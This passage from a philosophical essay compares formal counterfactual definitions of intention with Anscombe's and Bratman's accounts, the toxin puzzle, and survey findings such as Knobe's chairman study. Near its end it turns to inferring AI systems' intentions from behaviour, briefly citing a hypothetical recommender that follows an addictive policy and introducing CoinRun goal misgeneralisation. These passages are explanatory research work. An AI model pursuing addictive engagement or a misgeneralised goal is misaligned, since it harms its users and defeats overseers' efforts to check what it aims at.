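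If the avenger only wants the killer dead, he intends the death by the guarantee test, although the test doesn't show why he wants it. But often an avenger wants to do the killing himself. Suppose that killing the man is worth 10 to him, that the death is worth nothing if it happens any other way, and that shooting subtracts 1. Shooting is then worth 9. If the killer were going to die of a heart attack anyway, staying at home would be worth 0, so the avenger would still shoot. The death therefore fails the guarantee test, even though he is trying to kill the man. The deletion test gives the right answer here, since he would not shoot if the shot were not going to kill.

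Gratitude works similarly. A woman sends flowers to a neighbour who nursed her through an illness. Even if someone else were going to send the neighbour the same flowers, the woman would still want to send her own.

We could add a variable for whether the avenger has avenged his brother. Guaranteeing that he has would remove his reason to shoot, but we would have to imagine that he had taken revenge without doing anything. We could instead change the past and ask whether he would still shoot if his brother were alive. He would not, but he also would not shoot if he knew that his gun was unloaded, and the loaded gun is not his motive. We need Anscombe's point about harm, or something equivalent, to distinguish his motive from other conditions that his decision to shoot depends on.

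One defence of the formal accounts is that a definition of intention need not cover every motive. Anscombe herself treats "motive" as a wider notion than "intention", and Ward and colleagues set out to define only the intention with which an agent acts. But they also describe their definition as capturing the reasons for an agent's choice, and those reasons can include revenge and gratitude.

Idle actions cause less trouble. If someone doodles for no particular reason, then by the test he intends no outcome, and Anscombe would agree that he has no further aim. Davidson takes "for no reason" to mean that he has no reason beyond wanting to do it. If we represent that want as a variable for the pleasure of doodling, the test implies that he intends the pleasure, which makes "for no reason" a false answer to "Why?" even though he gave it honestly. So it is better to attach the utility to the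 action itself.

### Descriptions and variables

A model of the agent's beliefs captures some of the distinctions that Anscombe draws with descriptions. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to Smith. The model then has no variable for damaging Smith's property, so he can't intend to damage it.

Some descriptions don't correspond to a separate event, however. When a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, raising his arm *is* signalling. We can guarantee that the drivers behind him know he is turning, which is an effect of the signal, but not that he signals while doing nothing.

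Even where there is a suitable event, someone has to choose how to describe it. In the hired man's case, we used a variable for whether the cistern fills. A prosecutor might use one for whether it fills with *poisoned water*, since the man knows that no other water is available. If the cistern were guaranteed to fill with poisoned water, his employer would pay him and he would stay at home, so the variable passes the test and he counts as intending to fill the cistern with poisoned water. Anscombe denies this because she holds that he replenishes the supply intentionally, but not under the description "with poisoned water".

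A defender of the test could check each detail of the description separately. If the water were clean, the hired man would still pump, while the conspirator would stop, so the poison belongs only in the description of what the conspirator intends. But like other deletion tests, this one can count a detail as intended merely because it affects the agent's choice. Suppose another hired man would refuse to pump hot water because the handle would burn him. The coldness of the water affects his choice, so he would count as intending to fill the cistern with *cold* water. If we asked why he was pumping, he would say he was filling the cistern, and would mention the temperature only if we asked what would make him stop.

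## How does Bratman's account differ?

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from what someone has decided to do later, whereas Anscombe starts from what someone is doing now and asks why. He thinks intentions for the future show most clearly what intentions are for. They let us settle matters in advance, so we can coordinate our activities over time and with other people's. Bratman (1987) developed this idea at book length as the *planning theory* of intention, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans.

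### What a plan does

Suppose Priya decides on Monday to take the train to a friend's wedding on Saturday. On the planning theory, her intention has several roles:

- It settles a question. She stops weighing the train against the alternatives.
- It poses problems about means. She now has to buy a ticket and get to the station.
- It rules out incompatible options. She can't also agree to work on Saturday.
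- It guides what she does. On Saturday she sets out for the station, and if the bus isn't running she finds another way there.

Bratman holds that a person's intentions must be consistent in a way that their desires need not be. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing that they can't do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. Under the requirement he calls *strong consistency*, it must be possible to carry out all of one's intentions in a world where one's beliefs are true.

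We can also settle on one of two options that seem equally good. If Priya likes the train and the coach equally, picking the train need not change her probabilities or utilities, but from then on she looks up train times and ignores the coaches. Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs. The formal definitions do not include such a state.

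*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the plan-like view, which it describes as overwhelmingly predominant in philosophy. It argues that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the intended thing intentionally or trying and failing to do so, and that the two cases share no state of intention.

### The two bombers

Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* quotes at length Bratman's 1987 version of the terror bomber and the tactical bomber. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrorise the population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried a lot about this, but has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it.

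Bratman holds that only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children. The roles of a plan explain why. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill them, perhaps by finding out when the school is open. If dropping leaflets would lead the town to evacuate the school, he can't consistently plan to drop them first. If the children move to another building, he needs a new target. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to solve any problem about the children. He can drop the leaflets, and he still heads for the plant if the children move.

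Bratman adds that Strategic Bomber nevertheless kills the children *intentionally*. In his 1984 paper, he draws the same distinction with a runner who expects a marathon to wear down his sneakers. The runner is not looking for ways to wear them down, so he does not intend to. But if the sneakers are a family heirloom, and he notices the wear as he runs, he wears them down intentionally.

For the guarantee test, suppose that weakening the enemy is worth 10 to each bomber, the children's deaths −3, and flying the raid −1, so each raid is worth 6. All numbers in this section are illustrative. Suppose also that each bomber believes that only the loss of his own target will weaken the enemy.

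| What we guarantee if the bomber stays at base | Value to Terror Bomber | Value to Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The children die | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |
| The plant is destroyed | 0 | 10 |
| The enemy is weakened | 10 | 10 |

Under both the test and Bratman's account, Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths and Strategic Bomber does not, but the grounds differ. The test depends on what would give each man a reason to stay at base, whereas Bratman looks at what each man still has to work out, avoid and keep track of.

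The two approaches differ on a variant that Di Nucci discusses. Both bombers now believe that either loss would weaken the enemy, and both know that they can't cause one without the other. Di Nucci asks how the same goal and the same beliefs could produce different intentions. When either loss is enough to weaken the enemy, staying at base is worth 7 to both men if the deaths are guaranteed and 10 if the loss of the plant is guaranteed. By the guarantee test, both men therefore intend both losses, and Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children even though he is aiming only at the plant.

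The planning theory can still separate the two bombers, since they may have settled on different plans, with only one planning to follow the children if they move. This seems a better answer, but we can't calculate it from what the bombers believe and value. Di Nucci concludes that Terror Bomber's fault is that he chose to kill children when he thought another target would do just as well, and that we don't need the doctrine of double effect to explain why that is wrong.

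### Deciding on a package

Strategic Bomber took the deaths into account before he decided, so he arguably decided in favour of a whole package that included them. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, reports that Bratman rejects the step from deciding on this package to intending all of it. The formal accounts similarly assume that the agent chooses between complete outcomes, then use the guarantee test to identify which parts were his reasons.

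Bratman also doubts that an agent has to intend every necessary means. A skilled basketball player knows that his jump shot involves stopping on his left foot, but he may intend only to shoot, because his plans don't need that much detail. The guarantee test also implies that he doesn't intend the stop, since stopping on his left foot without shooting would score nothing. But the test gives the same result for a beginner who is concentrating on his feet and plans the stop as a separate step. Bratman's explanation depends on how the player has organised the task, which makes no difference to the test.

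### Two targets, one possible hit

The clearest disagreement concerns Bratman's example of a pair of video games. A player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and if he hits the target in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. He is also ambidextrous, so he can play a second game with his other hand.

Now suppose the two machines are linked. The player gets a reward for hitting either target, but if he is about to hit both, the machines shut down. He knows this, and plays both games anyway because it improves his chances of hitting one target. He hits target 1.

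Bratman uses the example against the *Simple View*, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it. The player hit target 1 intentionally, so on this view he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended that as well. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so intending both would be irrational. Since his strategy was reasonable, Bratman concludes that the player intended neither hit and that the Simple View is false.

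Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives a different result. Suppose the reward is worth 100 and each hand's aim is good 40% of the time, independently of the other. Playing one game is worth 40. If he plays both, he hits target 1 when the hand aiming at it has good aim and the other doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The same is true of target 2, so playing both is worth 48.

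The table gives the value of playing neither game. To guarantee the result at a target, we set that result to what it would have been if he had played both games.

| What we guarantee | Value of playing neither game |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The result at target 1 | 24 |
| The result at target 2 | 24 |
| The results at both targets | 48 |

Only the last row reaches 48, so the two results form a minimal set and he intends to affect each of them. Hitting target 1 is possible and better for him than missing it, so he intends to hit target 1. By the same reasoning, he intends to hit target 2. But he does not intend to hit both, because the definition requires the agent to give an intended outcome positive probability, and he knows that hitting both is impossible.

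He thus intends each hit but not the two together. The definition even implies that he intends to hit target 1 and miss target 2, and also to hit target 2 and miss target 1, because these two outcomes tie for best. Expanding the reference set to include playing just one game doesn't help, because he would still intend each hit.

This conflicts with Bratman's view of intentions. He thinks that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should not be irrational to intend both, because otherwise the two intentions can't be parts of a single plan.

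Someone might reply that the player has a good practical reason to be inconsistent, since that gives him the best chance of the reward. Bratman answers that the player only needs to *try* to hit each target, which he can do without intending to hit it. Another reply is that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman thinks this would be right for someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. But in the linked games, the player watches each target separately and adjusts his aim to it, and he stops aiming at target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

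Bratman suggests that the player may intend to try for each target, to hit each one if he can, or to hit one of the two. We could add a variable for hitting one of the two. If that outcome were guaranteed, playing neither game would be worth 48, so the player would count as intending it. But he would still count as intending each separate hit. To prevent this, we would need a rule that all the things an agent intends must be jointly possible. That rule would go further than Bratman, who regards inconsistent intentions as irrational but possible.

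A better defence of the test is that the formal accounts define a different kind of intention, acting with a further intention, which Bratman notes that his paper does not discuss. It seems fine to say that the player moves one hand with the aim of hitting target 1 and the other with the aim of hitting target 2. The 2024 definition also fits Bratman's judgment that if the player hits target 1, he intentionally causes that hit but does not intentionally cause the miss at target 2. The formal tests therefore describe what he was trying to achieve, but we shouldn't assume that these aims fit together into a plan.

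### Keeping a plan

On Friday, Priya hears about a coach that would get her to the wedding slightly more comfortably. Suppose the train is worth 20 to her and the coach 21. An agent who always picks the best option would switch, but Priya might not reopen the question because she has already settled it. The planning theory therefore has to explain when someone should reconsider, and the reprint of Bratman's 1987 book (Bratman 1999) lists a chapter on the subject.

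The formal definitions fit Priya's case poorly if she keeps to her plan. Under the 2018 definition, an agent intends an action only if no available action has higher expected utility. The coach is better, so she does not intend to take the train, even though she is doing exactly what she planned. If the reference set includes the coach, she does not intend any outcome by taking the train either, because the coach was already better before we guaranteed anything.

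We could reply that changing plans makes the new option less valuable. If looking into the coach and cancelling her ticket would take 2 off the coach's value, the coach is worth only 19 and even an optimiser would keep to the train. Changing plans probably has this effect in many cases, especially when other people have made arrangements that depend on them. But if Priya has to work out whether to reconsider every time she hears of another option, she loses one of the main benefits of having settled the question.

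Ward and colleagues say that their definition captures commitment because it concerns the agent's choice of a whole policy, which includes its future decisions. This would meet Ashton's requirement of commitment to future actions. But their formal models contain just one decision, so the agent never reaches a later point at which it could change its mind. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work.

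The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) shows why this matters. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the billionaire will pay you before the afternoon, so you don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

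Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness −5. If we model this as a single choice of policy at midnight, with payment for choosing to drink, then drinking is the best policy, because it is worth 95 and not drinking is worth 0. The guarantee test also gives the expected result. If you were going to be paid anyway, you would choose not to drink, which would be worth 100, so you choose to drink with the intention of getting the money.

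By tomorrow afternoon, however, you will either have the money or not. Drinking will then lower your utility by 5 and gain you nothing, so if you choose again, you won't drink. Kavka argued that if you can foresee this, you can't form the intention tonight to drink. Choosing a policy commits you only if something stops you from choosing again, and the definition assumes that something does without explaining what.

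The philosopher David Gauthier's view of commitment offers one explanation. In a passage quoted in *How can intentions make actions rational* (Mintoff 2022), he says that it can be rational to commit yourself to an action that you expect to be worse than an alternative when the time comes. On his view, you should then consider only actions compatible with the commitment, provided that keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition because it leaves you with 95, compared with 0 if you had made no commitment.

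If Gauthier is right, you can adopt the policy at midnight and carry it out. In the afternoon, however, not drinking has a higher expected utility, so the 2018 definition implies that you do not intend to drink even as you deliberately do so. The planning theory doesn't commit you to Gauthier's conclusion. Keeping a plan is useful when other arrangements depend on it or when reconsidering would waste effort, but neither consideration gives you a reason to drink a toxin after you have been paid.

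### Choice with commitment

AI researchers have built commitment into formal definitions of intention differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Cohen and Levesque's "Intention is choice with commitment" (1990) with starting much of this work. Cohen and Levesque use a modal logic, which adds operators such as "the agent believes that" to ordinary logic.

The choice in their title is among the courses of events that the agent believes possible. The agent selects some of these, and anything true in all the selected ones counts as a goal. The commitment is that some goals persist. An agent keeps a *persistent goal* until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or, in a more flexible version, that its reason for the goal no longer applies.

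This meets Bratman's demand for consistency automatically. The player of the linked games does not believe he can hit both targets, so no course of events he selects includes both hits, and he can't have each hit as a goal.

Side effects are harder to handle. In every course of events Strategic Bomber believes possible, the children die if he destroys the plant, so their deaths count as a goal in this technical sense. But the goal need not persist. If he learned that the blast would not reach the school, he would drop the goal, even though the deaths would be neither achieved nor impossible. In the same situation, Terror Bomber would look for another way to kill the children.

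Later *belief-desire-intention logics*, such as Rao and Georgeff's from 1991, follow Bratman more closely by giving intention its own operator. They also distinguish degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it no longer has the goal. None of these agents has to drop a plan just because a slightly better option appears, so the logics can represent Priya's decision to keep to the train.

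Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that Cohen and Levesque's logic can't represent an agent's utilities or express counterfactuals, so it can't be used to determine whether Bob would still burn his garage if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. They also describe the logic as requiring, roughly, that the agent has a plan it believes will succeed. This requirement is stricter than Bratman's own view, since he thinks he can intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home even though he knows he may well forget. The requirement would also imply that the plane's owner lacks intent, because his bomb will probably not explode.

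Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually take intention as primitive. This is true of the logics that give intention a separate operator, but not of Cohen and Levesque's, which defines it from goals and beliefs. Even in their logic, someone has to specify an agent's goals before deriving its intentions, whereas the guarantee test can show that an agent wants something only as a means.

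The opposite complaint is that the counterfactual tests don't account for time or persistence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that Cohen and Levesque's definition is complicated partly because it has to keep an agent committed to a plan over time. Their own definition is simpler because it covers a single action. To extend it to sequences of actions, we would need a rule for when an agent may abandon what it has started.

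*Towards Responsible AI* does include time, by calculating an "intention quotient" along the recorded path of an agent that makes a series of decisions. But this doesn't establish commitment, because an agent that keeps to its plan can follow the same path as one that recalculates the best action at every step. To tell them apart, we would have to offer each a slightly better option halfway through and see which one switches.

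## Do people judge intention in this way?

So far, we have checked the definitions against the verdicts of philosophers and lawyers. Psychologists have put similar cases to the public. People's answers fit the counterfactual tests fairly well when psychologists ask what someone acted *in order to* do, but not when they ask whether he did something *intentionally*.

### Strangers and brothers on the tracks

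Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their 2015 model on 100 people they recruited online. The participants read about Hank, who throws the switch in the trolley problem. In the 11 versions of the story, each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, and at least one track held a single person.

Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he threw it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to rate whether Hank thought that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

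People found Hank's action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They judged it less permissible for Hank to kill his brother than to kill a stranger, and less permissible to save his brother as the number of strangers who died rose. In every version, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill them, although he did both. They were most likely to say that he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he killed his brother.

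We can't use the definition to predict these answers without knowing what Hank wants, and the stories don't specify this. The model therefore includes an observer who starts with assumptions about Hank and updates them after seeing what he does. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. There is also a 55% chance that he values his brother as much as 30 strangers. The model multiplies the value of each track by a random number to account for other influences on Hank's choice.

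Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that when an action has both good and bad effects, moral judgments can depend heavily on which effects the agent intended. The 2015 model predicts permissibility from two scores, one for how likely it is that Hank intended to kill and one for the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The first score is weighted 80% and the second 20%.

The table shows what these values imply for five versions. The calculation is new to this comparison and assumes that the random numbers are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.

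| Hank saves | Hank kills | Probability that he intended to kill | Predicted share who find it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 8% | 81% |
| Five strangers | His brother | 21% | 67% |
| One stranger | One stranger | 19% | 65% |
| One stranger | Five strangers | 49% | 22% |
| His brother | Five strangers | 17% | 62% |

In the fourth row, the observer starts with an 81% probability that Hank wants nobody dead. If so, he would kill five people to save one only a sixth of the time, because of the random numbers, which contributes 0.135 to the total probability that he throws the switch. There is a 4% probability that he wants only the five dead and always throws the switch, which contributes 0.043. There is a 10% probability that he wants everyone dead and throws it five times out of six, which contributes 0.085. The last two add up to 0.128 of a total of 0.263,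 so an observer who sees Hank throw the switch puts the probability that he wants the five dead at 49%. If Hank saves his brother instead of a stranger, the observer has a more innocent explanation, so this probability falls to 17%.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers, or 0.95 with three adjustable values instead of five. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also plot predictions based on lives alone and on intention alone, but give no correlation for either. A model that only counts lives can't explain why it matters whether Hank saves his brother or a stranger. It is harder to tell how much the full model improves on one that uses only intention.

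The high correlation is also weaker evidence for the counterfactual definition than it seems. On an ordinary side track, killing the people there doesn't help to save anyone, so Hank intends their deaths only if he wants them dead. A model that treated everything Hank wanted and achieved as intended would make the same predictions. The loop version could distinguish the two models, because the agent needs the trolley to hit the man but doesn't want this for its own sake. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their model with earlier findings about the loop, but they didn't ask their own participants about it.

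### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

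Most people who read about the harm (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about the help (77%) said that he did not help it intentionally.

Knobe found a similar difference among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the move put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Knobe suggests that this may explain why people judged intention differently in the two kinds of case.

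Later work has reproduced the main result. In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German (2021) repeated the chairman experiment with 198 people. On a scale from 1 to 9, average agreement that the chairman acted intentionally was 7.26 when he caused harm and 3.06 when he helped.

The guarantee test gives the same result for both stories. Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the environment is worth nothing. If the harm were going to happen anyway, rejecting the programme would still be worth 0, so he would still start it. The same is true of the help, so by this test he intends neither. Oblique intention, as Ashton defines it, doesn't explain the difference either. The chairman is sure of both effects, and the definition doesn't depend on whether an effect is good or bad, so he obliquely intends both.

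### Are these two different questions?

A defender of the test can reply that Knobe asked what the chairman did intentionally, while the test defines the intention with which he acted. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) note that philosophers disagree about exactly how intentions relate to intentional actions. Knobe's result contradicts the formal accounts only if doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. Bratman rejected this claim, which is called the Simple View.

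The trolley experiment gives this reply some support. Its questions used the words "in order to", and people were less inclined to say that Hank acted to kill than that he acted to save. But Hank often had a good reason to throw the switch, and he never said that he didn't care about the victims. A better test would be to ask people both questions about the same chairman.

Even if the reply is right, we still have to explain what people mean by "intentionally". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe foreseen outcomes in general as things the agent brings about "intentionally", but this would include the help to the environment, which most people say is not intentional.

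Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes that people call a side effect intentional when the agent accepts it as a cost of getting a benefit, which is true of the harm but not the help. The account also covers cases with no moral element. For example, people say that a customer who pays an extra dollar for a larger drink pays it intentionally. However, the extra dollar is arguably a means of getting the drink, whereas the chairman doesn't need the harm to make a profit.

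### Changing what the agent wants

Quillien and German offer a different counterfactual account. They propose that people consider an outcome intentional to the degree that the agent's attitude towards it caused it, provided that the attitude did so by influencing the agent's decision.

On this account, people imagine other ways in which events could have gone, and judge one thing to be a strong cause of another if the two tend to vary together across these possibilities. They are more likely to imagine normal possibilities, including ones in which people behave as they should. Most people think that the chairman ought to care about the environment, so they imagine a chairman who does. Suppose that he valued it at 20 instead of 0:

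| | Environment worth 0 to him | Environment worth 20 to him |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful programme | 10, so he starts it | 10 − 20 = −10, so he rejects it |
| Helpful programme | 10, so he starts it | 10 + 20 = 30, so he starts it |

The agent's indifference affects whether the harm happens, but not whether the help does. The guarantee test keeps his values fixed and changes his circumstances. Quillien and German's account changes his values instead, and it also depends on which values other people think he should have.

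In their first study, one group rated how intentional 19 everyday events were, such as Anne watering her plants or sweating. Another group rated how far each event depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The correlation between the two sets of average ratings was 0.96. Three later studies compared the two judgments in less ordinary cases:

| Case | Did it intentionally | Attitude caused it | Top of scale |
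|---|---|---|---|
| Driver recognises her enemy and runs him over | 6.78 | 6.17 | 7 |
| Driver runs over her enemy by accident | 2.76 | 3.48 | 7 |
| Chairman harms the environment | 7.26 | 7.23 | 9 |
| Chairman helps the environment | 3.06 | 4.42 | 9 |
| Brain chip cools a room when an employee asks it to | 5.26 | 5.22 | 7 |
| Brain chip cools a room when it detects that an employee would like this | 3.15 | 4.64 | 7 |

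The last row supports the requirement that the attitude work through a decision. The employee's preference causes the cooling, but she doesn't decide to cool the room.

The chairman results are less decisive. The gap between harm and help is 4.20 points for intentionality but 2.81 for causation, so causal judgments may explain only part of the difference. The question in the helpful version is also awkwardly worded, because participants must judge whether the chairman's *not* caring caused the environment to benefit.

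Quillien and German consider the possibility that people judge causation from intentionality, and not the other way round. Their best evidence against this comes from a study with about 130 participants. In the study's scenario, Mr A almost always votes to approve funding requests, while Mr B almost always votes against them. This time both vote in favour, and a professor gets new computers.

When approval required both votes, people judged that Mr B gave her the computers more intentionally than Mr A did (5.67 versus 5.22 out of 7). When one vote was enough, they rated Mr A higher (5.39 versus 4.83). Judgments of causation reversed in the same way. This fits the account because Mr B normally votes no. His unusual yes vote decides the outcome if both votes are necessary, but if one is enough, Mr A's usual yes vote would have secured the funding anyway.

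A simpler theory, that unusual behaviour seems more intentional because it reveals more about what someone wants, can't explain the reversal. Participants thought Mr B's vote revealed more about his wishes under both voting rules. However, the differences in intentionality ratings were only about half a point, and a general tendency to blame people might still contribute to the much larger effect in the chairman's case.

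### Luck and unlikely means

Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* extends the account to people who succeed by luck. In one experiment, 198 participants read about expert and unskilled marksmen who each hit a target. On average, they rated the experts 6.65 out of 7 for hitting it intentionally, and the unskilled marksmen 5.19. Skill made less difference when the target was the marksman's aunt, whom he wanted to kill for an inheritance. Participants also rated whether the marksman hit the target because he wanted to, and these ratings followed the same pattern. They predicted ratings of intentionality better than did ratings of whether he knew how to hit the target, or of whether pulling the trigger made a hit more likely.

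Luck doesn't affect the guarantee test in the same way. Like the plane's owner with his unreliable bomb, an unskilled marksman intends the result he hopes for, just as an expert would. This seems to describe his aim correctly, but in an earlier experiment only 28% of people said such a marksman hit the bull's-eye intentionally. The chairman is the reverse case, since people say he intentionally did something he wasn't aiming to do.

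People also seem to take the real odds into account, not just the agent's beliefs. In experiments that Quillien reviews, most people said that a skilled bowler intentionally knocked down some pins, although he wrongly believed that they were almost impossible to move. Most denied that a girl intentionally got a tasty gumball from a machine that held few tasty ones, although she believed that most were tasty. The formal tests would use only the agent's beliefs.

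People do not always apply "intentionally" to a necessary means. In one example, Joan pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random, hoping to open box eight, which contains poison that will kill Bill. Box eight opens and he dies. People tend to say she killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. By the guarantee test, she intends both, because she would have no reason to pull the lever if box eight were going to open anyway.

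Quillien explains the difference by imagining that Joan had different wishes. If she hadn't wanted Bill dead, she wouldn't have pulled the lever. But if she had wanted to open box three instead of box eight, she would still have pulled it, and box eight might still have opened. An experiment on similar cases only partly supported this explanation.

Quillien and German's account can't replace the guarantee test, because it applies only to outcomes that happen. If Bill had survived, Joan's wish to kill him would not have caused his death, but she would still have pulled the lever in order to kill him.

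### Should a definition follow ordinary usage?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want their definitions both to explain commonsense intuitions and to help AI systems judge moral responsibility. Surveys can directly test whether the definitions achieve the first aim. They are less decisive about the second because ordinary language is not, as Knobe says, a "court of final appeal", and people may be wrong when they call a side effect intentional.

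Copying ordinary usage could also make the definition less useful for judging responsibility, because blameworthiness is already a separate part of responsibility. If people call the chairman's harm intentional partly because they blame him for it, judging responsibility with a definition that matched their answers would count the blame twice.

Ordinary usage matters more for legal definitions. Ashton and Franklin point out that common-law countries have often left "intent" undefined, assuming that jurors share a concept of it. Surveys can help predict how jurors will apply the word and which verdicts a formal definition might change.

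Ashton and Franklin describe the asymmetry that Knobe found as a bias. Whether that is fair depends on what causes the asymmetry. If people call the harm intentional because they want to condemn the chairman, there is good reason to leave the asymmetry out of a definition of intention. But if Quillien and German are right, people are consistently applying a causal concept, and we should not correct them merely because the guarantee test measures something else.

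The same difference in meaning could cause trouble in rules for AI. Ashton and Franklin report that in their experiments, people attributed intent to algorithms in much the same way as to humans. If a rule forbids a system to harm people "intentionally", the public may expect the rule to cover harms that the system foresees and ignores, but a developer who uses the guarantee test to check compliance would not count those harms as violations.

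## Can intentions be inferred from behaviour, including that of AI systems?

To apply the guarantee test to an AI system, a developer has to know what the system believes and values. We wrote down Bob's probabilities and utilities ourselves, but nobody can look them up inside a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that doesn't require them. To apply it, we guarantee an outcome, let the system respond, and see whether its behaviour changes.

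We sometimes judge people in this way. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) asks how we could tell whether people light their fireplaces for heat or for light. Heat is one of their reasons if they leave the fire unlit when the room is already warm, and light is not one of their reasons if they light the fire just as often in bright rooms as in dark ones at the same temperature. Compagno finds the same idea in Anscombe, whose remark that we contradict an intention if we tell the agent that "it will happen whether you do P or not" corresponds to the guarantee test.

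### The behavioural definition

Ward and colleagues describe a system by its *policy oracle*, a mapping from each altered environment to the policy the agent would follow there. Bob's policy oracle gives "always light the fire" in the original situation, "never light the fire" if the insurer will pay anyway, and "always light the fire" if Alice's car will be destroyed anyway. An observer who knew only these three facts could conclude that Bob intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

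Under the formal definition, an agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if guaranteeing it, perhaps together with other outcomes, would change the agent's policy, and no smaller guarantee would. As in the original definition, the guarantee may apply in only some settings. The definition doesn't mention utilities.

The policy oracle follows Kenton and colleagues' account of agency, which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if the environment changed in relevant ways, such as by giving their actions different effects. A river that floods a village is not an agent by this definition, because it would take the same course if the village were already under water. The same experiments can therefore help show both whether something is an agent and what it intends.

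### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition is equivalent to their original one, which uses the agent's beliefs and utilities, under two assumptions:

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, which means that under every intervention it follows a policy with the highest expected utility.
2. The agent follows its policy π instead of an alternative π′ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

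For the first direction of the proof, suppose that guaranteeing some outcomes makes the agent switch from π to π′. The guarantee gives those outcomes the values that π would have produced, so it doesn't change the expected utility of π. Since the agent is robustly optimal, π′ with the guarantee must be at least as good as π. This gives EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, Y ← π in W), which is the inequality in the original definition.

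Suppose this inequality holds. If π′ is strictly better than π under the guarantee, the agent switches because of the first assumption. If the two policies are equally good, it switches because of the second.

Bob's garage shows why we need the second assumption. If the garage is certain to be destroyed anyway, all his policies are equally good, so a robustly optimal Bob could still light the fire. An observer would then wrongly conclude that he did not intend to destroy the garage. The second assumption prevents this mistake by requiring that he light the fire only when that is strictly better than not lighting it.

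But the assumption excludes some systems we might want to test. The recommender follows the addictive policy even though the helpful one is just as good, so the theorem doesn't cover the comparison between those two policies.

The proof also covers only one guarantee at a time and leaves out minimality. This can matter if the agent has several alternatives, but not if it has only one. Daniel the philanthropist would switch to programme 2 if the schools in programme 1 were guaranteed, so the behavioural definition implies that he does not intend to support the clinics. An experimenter could avoid this result by limiting his choice to programme 1 or nothing.

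Even when the definitions agree, they can both be wrong, as they are about Nora and her noisy housemate.

### When the agent is not optimal

An agent that acts out of habit may not change its behaviour when the outcome it wants is guaranteed. A man who waters his garden every evening, even after heavy rain, is still trying to keep his plants alive. But he would keep watering even if their survival were guaranteed, so the behavioural definition implies that he doesn't intend to keep them alive.

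A milder reluctance to change plans also causes problems for the test. Suppose Bob switches policies only if he would gain more than 10. He still stops lighting the fire if the payment is guaranteed, because never lighting it is then worth 100 and always lighting it is worth 55. But he keeps lighting it if the loss of the garage is guaranteed, because he has nothing to gain by stopping. The test therefore shows that he intends to get the payment, which is his end, but fails to show that he intends to lose the garage, which is his means.

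An erratic agent creates the opposite problem. If its behaviour changes with any change in its surroundings, almost any guarantee will seem to reveal an intention. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and say that this is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. An experimenter can partly guard against the problem by repeating the test and by also making changes that shouldn't matter. If these irrelevant changes alter the behaviour as often as the guarantee does, the agent's response to the guarantee is not evidence of an intention.

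### Two agents that play CoinRun

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. By default, the player starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right end. In 2022, Langosco et al. and Shah et al. used the game to study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there.

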